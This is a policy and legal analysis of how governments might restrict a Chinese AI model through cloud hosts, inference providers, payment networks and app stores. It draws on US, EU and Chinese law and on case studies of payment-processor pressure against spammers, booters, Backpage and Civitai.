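A start-up with ten employees has even less reason to comply. It may choose K3 because an American model would use up its money months sooner, and the government is unlikely to inspect it. Some start-ups will come under a buyer rule later, when a large customer asks which models they use or a company like SpaceX wants to buy them. If a start-up has built its whole product around K3 by then, replacing the model will take longer. Many others will fail or stay small and never come under the rule.

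Employees can also use a forbidden model without telling their employer. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. The survey covered AI tools in general, so it does not show how many used Chinese ones. An employer can block DeepSeek's website on the office network and control which programs staff install on company laptops, but it can't see what someone types into a private phone. A contractor that only has to make a reasonable inquiry, as under Section 889, can therefore honestly report that it uses no Chinese AI even if some of its staff use DeepSeek.

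Employees' unapproved use of AI models is worse for data security than approved use. If Airbnb removed Qwen and an employee pasted a guest's complaint into DeepSeek's app instead, the guest's details would go to China. Employees have little reason to do this if the replacement works well, so a company that has to drop a Chinese model should have a replacement ready the same day.

The committees also worry that attackers will use Chinese models to break into computer systems. Duties on buyers barely affect that danger, because attackers could still download Qwen even if Airbnb replaced every copy it runs.

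## What the law allows governments to demand of intermediaries

Suppose a fraudster rents two servers from an American cloud host, runs Kimi K3 on them and cheats hundreds of people. Under current American law, the victims would probably lose a lawsuit against the host, even if it had ignored complaints about this customer. They would have a better chance if the host had helped the fraud in some way beyond renting out the servers.

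### When an American supplier answers for a customer's crime

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that covers anyone who aids and abets such an attack by knowingly giving substantial help. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their sites to recruit members and raise money. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

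*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023, Justia) sets out the test's three parts. Someone must have committed a wrongful act, the defendant must have been generally aware of its part in something illegal, and the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the act itself. The family met only the first two parts. To decide whether help was substantial, courts look at the nature of the act, how much the defendant helped and for how long, whether it was present at the time, its relationship with the wrongdoer, and its state of mind. Strong evidence of knowledge can make up for modest help, and vice versa.

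ISIS had used the sites on the same terms as everyone else, and the family could not identify a law requiring the companies to drop customers who misused the sites. The Court added that even if such a duty had existed, the companies' inaction would not have counted as aiding and abetting the attack. A legislature that wants to hold hosts liable for failing to cut off criminals therefore has to make that failure itself unlawful, because a judge is unlikely to treat it as complicity.

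The Court applied the same reasoning to goods in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. Justice Kagan's opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not identified which dealers did so. A cloud host is in a similar position when it rents machines to an inference provider and one of the provider's thousands of customers commits fraud.

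Kagan contrasted this with a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as the average doctor needed. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. A host would come close to this if the police warned it about a customer and it then offered that customer cheaper servers.

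The Supreme Court narrowed liability further in March 2026, though only for copyright. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally. Over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for illegal sharing and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged it or sold a service tailored to it. If the same rule applied outside copyright, an inference provider would not be liable for users' misuse of K3 just because it served the model to the general public, but it could be liable if it advertised a version for writing malware.

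In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa objects that the majority treated a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no contact with its customers after the sale, but a service provider can stop serving a customer once it learns what the customer is doing. His objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to inference providers than to Cox. Two justices who agreed with the result would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability, but thought Cox could not tell who in a household had shared the files. An inference provider that can read the requests from one paying account could often tell who was responsible.

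One trial court has been more willing to hold a cloud company responsible. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI, partly by supplying cloud services. The judge found the case different from Taamneh because Google offered these services only to sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character.AI's needs. The industry group NetChoice (2025) told the court that the ruling conflicted with Taamneh. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* warns that cloud and hardware providers could now face similar suits.

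That warning probably overstates the risk to an ordinary host. Character.AI's technology came out of Google, and Garcia alleged that Google's staff had studied its dangers. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the facts could have looked quite different once Google could present evidence. Google never had to do so, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No appeals court reviewed the ruling.

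Victims can also sue for negligence, which is mostly a matter of state law and does not require proof that the firm meant to help the wrongdoer. They must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, but courts rarely require a business to protect strangers from its customers. In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at a university. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A host that never saw the conversation would have a stronger defence.

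### Section 230 and text written by a model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe when it was full of scam apps. A repository that stores other people's models could also argue that Section 230 protects it.

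The protection does not cover information that the service itself helped to create, even in part. When a customer asks K3 for a fraudulent email, the inference provider's machines produce the words using a model that Moonshot trained. It is unclear whether the provider has helped to create the email or only carried out the customer's instructions. In January, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) described the question as undecided.

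Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that judges usually decide chatbot cases under ordinary rules on defective products, negligence and defamation rather than under Section 230. OpenAI did not need Section 230 to win a defamation case in Georgia in 2025, because it had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a suit over false statements by Google's AI about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Another court let a case against Meta continue on the theory that Meta's AI tools for advertisers can make the company a creator of unlawful advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that this court had only assumed the allegations were true.

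A firm that Section 230 eventually protects may still have to pay for a long lawsuit. In August 2026 a federal appeals court for the western states held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it this protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that this will hurt small services as well as large ones. Such costs give providers another reason to drop K3.

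### What would need a new statute

Congress or a state legislature would have to pass a law to make hosts or inference providers routinely liable for their customers' crimes. The law would need to define firms' duties, make firms liable for breaching them, and specify how the duties fit with Section 230. A state could not settle the last point, because federal law overrides state law. Congress has made exceptions to Section 230 before, including one for sex trafficking in the 2018 law known as FOSTA.

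The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI developers and to "deployers" who misuse their systems, according to the National Law Review. A host that only rents out machines is probably neither a developer nor a deployer.

The president can impose some restrictions without a new statute. Export controls and purchasing rules already restrict whom hosts serve and what contractors use. The Commerce Department can also forbid some dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, an authority based largely on an emergency-powers law. But that law does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on this exception to block an order against TikTok. Moonshot could argue that K3's weights are informational materials too.

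The two parts of the hosting order that Trump officials considered in 2025 therefore have different legal footing. The president might have the power to forbid American firms to host Chinese models, but an executive order cannot by itself give victims a right to sue those firms for damages. Officials could try to make the firms accept liability by contract in exchange for permission to host, but the firms would probably challenge that in court.

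### Whether weights are speech

A ban on publishing or hosting a model may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it or post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who had written an encryption program, sued for the right to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

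In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning it required official permission before publication. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. But the full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. The panel's decision is therefore not binding precedent.

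Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more limited ruling from another appeals court in 2000. The court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it. The government can regulate that function if the regulation serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts speech no more than necessary.

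Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because a programmer can learn Bernstein's method by reading his program, but nobody can learn much by reading K3's 2.8 trillion numbers. However, researchers study weights with software and publish modified versions as part of their work. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are protected. If a court followed the approach in Junger's case, a rule against selling access to K3 would probably be easier to defend than a rule against posting its files. A law requiring safety tests before a repository could publish any model would look most like the licensing system that Bernstein challenged.

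A separate question is whether the First Amendment protects K3's answers. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, generally has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar argument that, without protection for chatbots' output, a government could dictate their answers about gender or marriage. The judge in Garcia's case was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, a position Goldman calls clearly wrong. A ban on K3 would be especially hard to defend if it were justified by the political opinions in the model's answers, and would have a better chance if it were justified by security or economic dependence.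 The Supreme Court's 2025 decision to uphold the TikTok law suggests that judges will take those latter reasons seriously.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials can try to avoid these limits by asking firms to drop a model voluntarily. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban books, but its letters mentioned prosecution, and police officers visited distributors to see what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship.

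In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this would be illegal coercion if true. Officials may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it, but may not threaten companies in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. Judges look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. In 2015, an appeals court used similar reasoning to rule against a sheriff who had pressed card companies to drop the advertising site Backpage.

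The security agencies' September 2026 advisory on Chinese models looks lawful by this standard if it only gave information and advice. A Commerce official who told a cloud company that its chip licences would arrive faster once it dropped K3 would be coercing the company, but the coercion would violate the First Amendment only if K3's weights or answers count as speech.

Such cases are hard to win. A host that depends on the government for licences and contracts may prefer to comply quietly. Its customers can sue, but weeks after the Vullo decision the Court dismissed a case by social media users who could not show that officials, rather than the platforms, had caused the removal of their posts. The NRA's claim for damages failed in 2025, when an appeals court held that the law had not been clear enough at the time for Vullo to be personally liable.

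### European duties on sellers, users and hosts

European law assigns more duties in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that brings a high-risk AI system into the EU, such as software for choosing job applicants, must check that the maker has tested and documented it. Distributors must check for the required marking and instructions, and stop supplying a system they have reason to think breaks the rules. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it appears dangerous.

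These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The duties apply to finished systems, not to models as such. A recruitment program built on K3 would be covered, but Hugging Face does not become a distributor of a high-risk system by storing K3's weights.

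The act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For K3, the Commission would send this demand to Moonshot. It has no equivalent power under the act to order Amazon or Hugging Face to remove the model, so the demand would achieve little if Moonshot ignored it or if others kept distributing the weights. National authorities have somewhat more power over finished systems. If a product poses a serious risk and no other measure works, they can order online firms to remove or block access to offers for it.

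The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from having to write technical documentation for regulators or appoint a representative in the EU. They lose these exemptions if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Moonshot's K3 may not qualify for the exemptions even without that presumption, because its licence requires some commercial users to make a separate agreement, and the Commission's guidelines exclude such licences.

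Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing K3's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who removes them takes on none of those duties.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, a host is not liable for illegal material its customers store unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. It must give people a way to report such material and respond to official orders, but governments cannot require it to monitor everything its customers store. An EU country could therefore order a host to remove a particular illegal model, but probably could not lawfully require it to search all customers' files for copies.

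An inference provider has a weaker claim to this protection because it produces K3's answers itself. Techdirt reports that a Munich court held Google directly responsible for AI summaries above its search results that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court's reasoning was similar: it treated the summaries as Google's own content.

New EU product liability rules will apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to pay for injuries and some other losses caused by defective products, even without proof that they were careless. Importers will also be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The rules will help people injured by faulty AI products more than people cheated by fraudsters using AI, since a model that writes a convincing email on request is not obviously defective.

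### China's registration checks

China already makes intermediaries check AI services before the public can use them. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A company that builds on an approved model can complete a simpler registration with a provincial office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing.

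App stores have had to enforce these requirements since January 2023, when rules on AI-generated media took effect. A store must check an app's security assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check how it labels that content. Apple reportedly removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the August 2023 rules took effect. Regulators said they had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, including unregistered services.

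A Chinese app store can reject any app that lacks a filing, so it rarely has to recognise a renamed or modified model. But this means every lawful public chatbot needs approval, and officials also use the assessment to enforce political censorship. A similar American law would probably be unconstitutional, at least where it applied to speech.

China's rules also leave out much private use. They cover generative AI services offered to the public and exempt companies and researchers that develop or use the technology without offering it publicly. A company can run an unregistered model for its own engineers, and a person who has downloaded the weights can run one at home. Fraud is still punishable under other Chinese laws, but no app store checks the model before they use it.

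## What pressure through payment processors achieved

Most customers of online sellers want to pay by card, so Visa and Mastercard can hurt a seller whom the police cannot find. Trademark owners, campaigners and governments have all tried to use this power, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### How a card network enforces a rule

An online card payment involves the customer, the bank that issued the card, a network such as Visa, the shop, and the shop's bank, called the acquiring bank. The shop sends the card number and the price to the acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank for approval through the network. If the issuing bank approves, the money usually arrives about a day later.

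Visa enforces its rules through the acquiring bank, because that is the party it has a contract with. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how this works against a shop that sells pirated software. The software's maker buys a copy undercover and complains to Visa, which uses the payment to identify the bank that received the money. Visa tells the bank to act against the shop and fines it if the sales continue. The fines rise with each round of violations, and Visa can ultimately stop the bank from serving any merchants.

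The bank's contract usually lets it pass a fine on to the shop, and it already holds some of the shop's money. With risky businesses such as online pharmacies, banks commonly keep back 10% of sales for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A pharmacy that sells $1 million of pills a month (an invented figure) could have up to

10% × $1,000,000 × 6 = $600,000

in its bank's hands at any time, and may lose all of it if the bank closes the account.

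The shop then has to find another bank. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud, illegal sales or too many disputed payments. An entry normally stays on the list for five years, and banks must check the list before they accept a new merchant. A bank may still accept a listed merchant, but few want to, so dishonest merchants often apply again through a new company.

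The networks do not always use these powers. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* investigates why Visa and Mastercard rarely shut down scammers. Visa answered that it requires its member banks to make merchants follow its standards, but the banks earn fees from the merchants they are supposed to discipline. In the most successful campaigns against sellers, an outsider bought the goods, traced the account and kept complaining.

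### Spam, pills and pirated software

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the weakest point in the spam business. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and followed them to shops that sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders and learned which bank had received the money for 76 of them.

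Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases, and three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. One bank in Azerbaijan served the shops behind more than 60% of it. These percentages assume that every shop of the same brand used the same bank, which the test purchases almost always confirmed.

The spammers depended on a few companies for other services too. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of their domain names. But a spammer could replace a domain name within minutes for a few dollars, while a new merchant account took days or weeks of paperwork. Levchenko and colleagues found no middleman who would supply one in under five days. They kept making purchases for four months after the study, and although many sellers changed banks in that time, only one new bank appeared.

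Pressure therefore works only when suppliers are few and slow to replace. Few inference providers offer Kimi K3, but they resemble the registrars more than the banks, because a customer can often switch providers by changing an address and an access key.

*Click Trajectories* only predicted that pressure on banks would hurt the sellers. *Priceless* tested the prediction after Visa tightened its rules in June 2011 and trademark owners began to complain systematically. The study covered 40 sales programmes, 25 for medicines and 15 for software. Each programme ran its own shops, took the payments, and paid independent spammers a commission for bringing in customers. Over two years the researchers placed 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint about it.

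The researchers also recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme that had lost an account:

| Result of the next purchase | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank took the payment | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank took the payment | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
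| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints mostly drove sellers to a different bank. Pharmacies that had received a complaint were no more likely to stop selling than those that had not. Software sellers that had received one were about twice as likely to stop, but this finding is based on only 16 accounts, and some purchases may have failed because the seller recognised an undercover buyer. Moving was still expensive, because a seller could leave more than $1 million behind at the old bank.

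The software campaign probably did better because it was more thorough. One large software maker complained about all the programmes and then about each new account they opened, so any bank that accepted a programme could expect trouble within weeks. In late November 2011 one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that the programme was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards somebody wrote on a Russian forum that all the software programmes had closed.

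The trade in medicines was larger and more profitable, and fewer of its sellers faced complaints, but its sellers still had serious trouble. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that the manager of a pharmacy programme posted a long message that June explaining to puzzled spammers why such programmes could not keep reliable card processing. His explanation began with Visa's new rules.

Some sellers adapted by trying to catch undercover buyers. They telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of a driving licence, which also frightened off real customers. After one programme began demanding photo identification, a spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed. Two programmes that sold pirated software stopped selling the complaining company's products. Only a trademark's owner could complain, so they kept their banks and went on pirating other companies' software.

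Others lied about what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacies' payments had the correct code. By mid-2012 about 70% had a wrong one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software programme ran its payments through a car-rental agency in Spain. Software sellers who turned to PayPal or Bitcoin had little success.

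Some firms later made a business of helping counterfeiters evade this pressure. In a talk, McCoy (2016) described these "rogue payment facilitators", which sold card processing designed to keep working despite complaints. Counterfeiters had come to depend on these firms to stay profitable, which suggests that the pressure was still raising their costs but had not put them out of business.

### PayPal and attacks for hire

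*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) studied "booters", criminal websites that flood other people's internet connections with traffic until they stop working. The customers, who were mostly unskilled, paid between $10 and $300 a month and chose their victims on a web form. Many of the victims were home users and gaming servers.

In the spring of 2014 the researchers watched 23 booters for about six weeks. They then began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated the accounts and froze the money in them. PayPal could act faster than a card network because it held the sellers' accounts itself.

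The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from about eight days before the campaign to about three once it began. The share of time that booters could not take PayPal rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 booters shut down during the study, and most of the rest turned to other payment methods, such as Bitcoin.

The booters that stayed open also tried to keep using PayPal. Two of them changed accounts so often that they avoided long interruptions. Some sent customers to PayPal through an intermediate website, so that PayPal could not see which site the customers came from. Others made customers ask for payment details in a private message, which hid the account from the researchers' software but annoyed people who wanted to start an attack immediately.

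Bitcoin kept the booters in business, but they seem to have lost customers by relying on it. At a booter that accepted only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% of registered users paid, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that accepted PayPal. Part of the gap may come from press coverage of the Bitcoin-only booter, which probably attracted people who were merely curious. But in 42 of the 225 messages to its support desk, people mentioned wanting to pay by PayPal.

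This gives some reason to hope that small obstacles will deter unskilled users of AI models. The booters' customers wanted to do harm and had already found a service that would do it for them, yet many apparently gave up rather than buy bitcoins. However, Karami and colleagues measured payments and closures, not whether victims suffered fewer attacks. Far more people know how to use cryptocurrency now than in 2014, so the same campaign would probably achieve less today.

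### The gambling payment law of 2006

Congress turned payment pressure into a legal duty with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. American prosecutors had trouble reaching betting sites in places such as Gibraltar and Antigua. The act made it a crime for a gambling business to accept payments for illegal online bets, and required regulators to make banks and card networks block those payments. From June 2010, banks had to comply with the regulators' rules.

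The card networks already had a code for gambling, so a bank could refuse any online payment that carried it. Levchenko and colleagues cited this kind of blocking as a model for their proposal that American banks refuse payments to the few foreign banks that served spammers.

The law worked quickly on companies with a reputation and shareholders to protect. PartyGaming, which ran a leading poker site and was listed on the London Stock Exchange, stopped taking bets from Americans as soon as President Bush signed the act. Two privately owned rivals, PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, stayed in the American market and gained many of the players PartyGaming had given up.

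In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of both sites. They alleged that the sites had disguised gambling payments as purchases of jewellery and golf balls from fake online shops, and had persuaded small, struggling American banks to process payments in return for investment. The payment rules had made the sites' business more expensive and more obviously criminal, but both sites stopped offering real-money games to Americans only when the criminal charges forced them to.

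The act also led banks to refuse lawful payments. It protected them from lawsuits if they blocked a payment they reasonably believed to be illegal, and it gave them little reason to let a doubtful one through. Some refused every payment with the gambling code. When New Jersey's first licensed online casinos opened in 2013, many residents' cards did not work there. In 2015 the card networks introduced separate codes for licensed gambling, which let banks distinguish it from other gambling.

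### Backpage after the card companies left

Backpage was a classified advertising site whose adult section had many advertisements for prostitution, including some for trafficked children. Section 230 had protected it from most lawsuits. In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead. He demanded that they stop letting people use their cards on the site and mentioned the federal law on money laundering. Both companies did so within days. Backpage was a very small customer for them, so they had almost nothing to gain by defending it.

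Backpage sued the sheriff, and in November 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *Backpage v. Dart* that he had probably violated the First Amendment by threatening the card companies. He had no authority to shut the site down himself, and the card companies' departure affected lawful advertisements as well as illegal ones.

The court ordered Dart to stop his threats, but it could not make Visa and Mastercard serve Backpage again, and they did not. So when a firm gives in to an unlawful threat, the target can win in court and still not get the service back.

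Backpage survived for almost three more years. It made adult advertisements free for a time and accepted cheques, gift cards and Bitcoin. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty in 2018 and admitted that the company had also tricked card companies by making its charges appear to come from other websites. The site closed only when the FBI seized it that April. Backpage had needed revenue as much as any pharmacy, but it was already large when the card companies withdrew, and its advertisers were willing to use less convenient ways to pay.

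### The removal of games from Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter to payment companies about video games that depicted rape and incest. The letter named Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and itch.io, a smaller site where independent creators sell their work. Within about a week, Steam's owner, Valve, had banned content that broke its payment processors' rules and removed many adult games.

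Itch.io, the smaller company, acted more drastically. On 24 July it hid all its adult works from its search pages. Press reports put the number at more than 20,000, including many that were legal and that nobody had complained about. The company said it could not rely on creators' labels to identify the offending works and had to act quickly to keep its payment services. A cloud host that had to find K3 among its customers' workloads, and could rely only on what customers said they were running, might also block more than it was required to.

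Nobody accepted responsibility for the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, but that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that might damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because Mastercard had written a vague rule and the processors, who could be fined for breaking it, read it broadly. Hamdani predicted this kind of over-blocking. Creators who wanted to appeal also could not tell whom to ask.

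About a week later, itch.io began returning adult works to its search pages, starting with the free ones. It was still negotiating with payment companies over paid works.

### Civitai and its models of real people

Civitai, a model-sharing site, provides the closest case to a rule against particular AI models. Most of its models are small add-ons that teach a larger image model a new style, character or face. The site earns money from memberships and from "Buzz", a currency that users spend to generate images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied Civitai and Hugging Face shortly before Civitai's troubles began. It found almost 35,000 models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times.

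Civitai first tried to keep its card processor by making concessions. In April 2025 it banned content that depicted incest or self-harm, made models of real people harder to find, and stopped their makers from earning money with them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The concessions were not enough to keep the processor. On 20 May, Civitai warned users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop that Friday, and the processor then left a day early.

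On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) notes that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from the payment companies may not have been the only cause, although they set the deadline.

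Users had time to save some of the models. 404 Media reported that they began organising their archive on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules, and stepped up the work once it announced the ban. They moved about 5,000 models to Hugging Face, equal to about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had found before the ban. Nobody knows how many others survived on private computers, but after 15 million downloads, most of the popular ones probably did.

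Many users then moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar commercial site (404 Media 2025). By July, payment processors had put pressure on that site too, and it restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment pressure was harder to use against the copies on Hugging Face, because the volunteers who uploaded them did not charge for them. Those copies broke Hugging Face's own rules, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that such models were still easy to find there after the ban, and that most of them seemed to come from the Civitai archive.

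Wang, Xu and Lin (*Monet*, 2026) traced the copying on a larger scale. They searched eight sites for image models whose makers advertised a use that at least one major site restricts. This broad definition covers legal pornography and copyrighted cartoon characters as well as models of real people. They found 8,318 such models on CivArchive, a catalogue that preserves models from other sites and publishes no content policy. Civitai had already removed 997 of them.

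The copying was fast, with 79% of the models that CivArchive added in April 2025 arriving on the 24th, the day after Civitai's first rule change. That change also did little to discourage new work, since 451 new models of this kind appeared on Civitai in April and 446 in May.

But the archive depended on few people for its size. CivArchive mostly points to files stored elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to just 424 accounts on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face closed those accounts and watched for new ones, it could damage the archive far more than any payment company could.

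People who wanted the deleted models could still get them in 2026. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, spent 41 days studying a section of the message board 4chan where users make fake sexual images of real people for one another, mostly without payment. Of the sexually explicit models that users shared there, 98.7% came through a single public archive. Of the models from that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original sites at least once, but all of these could still be downloaded.

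The technology had also changed. Making a model of a particular person used to take about 20 photographs, which made celebrities the easiest targets. Newer tools need only one photograph and no model of the victim. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the images and videos they identified showed people who were not celebrities. A ban on models of real people doesn't affect these newer tools, so it probably prevents a smaller share of the abuse now than it did in May 2025.

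Civitai stayed in business by dividing its service. In October 2025 it relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site that takes cards and allows only content suitable for work, while the main site kept its adult content and relied on other ways to pay (Civitai, 2025). A contractor that keeps one version of its software with K3 and another without it is dividing its product for the same reason.

### Payments for AI models

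Governments have noticed payment companies' influence over this market. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to cut off sellers of deepfake pornography and of tools to make it, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Such a request can't stop people who offer the pornography or the tools for free.

An inference provider that sells access to K3 is in this position. If Visa treated K3 like counterfeit medicine, most providers that take cards would drop it quickly. Large customers usually pay by invoice and bank transfer, so a ban by the card networks alone would mainly affect individuals and small companies. Like the booters, a criminal who sold subscriptions to a version of K3 without safeguards could take Bitcoin, but he would probably lose many of the unskilled customers who need his service most.

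A person who runs a downloaded model privately sells nothing and pays nobody for the model. If he rents a server to run it, his payment to the cloud host looks the same to his bank whichever model he uses. If he runs a small model such as Mage-Flow on his own computer, he may have made no relevant payment since buying the graphics card.

Fraudsters are a partial exception, because they have to collect money from their victims. A bank that stops a suspicious transfer can prevent the loss without knowing whether K3, another model or a person wrote the scam email.

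## What pressure through web hosts, app stores and platforms achieved

A free service can ignore Visa, but it still needs servers and an internet connection, and a phone app usually needs to be in Apple's and Google's stores. Governments, journalists and campaigners have pressured the companies that supply these.

### The TikTok law

The closest legal precedent for a ban on hosting Kimi K3 is a law Congress passed in April 2024 against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Unless ByteDance sold the app, the law would bar app stores from distributing or updating it in the United States and other firms from hosting it for American users. The law did not forbid anyone to use TikTok. The text on the government's GovInfo site defines hosting broadly enough to include cloud hosting and rented virtual servers.

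A company that broke the law could owe up to $5,000 for every American who used the app as a result. TikTok had more than 170 million American users, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), so a company that served all of them risked a penalty of

170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion.

The law barred the Attorney General from pursuing individual users.

ByteDance had 270 days to sell. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. The sale had to end any cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. It also had to end Chinese control, which the law defined to include a Chinese stake of 20% or more.

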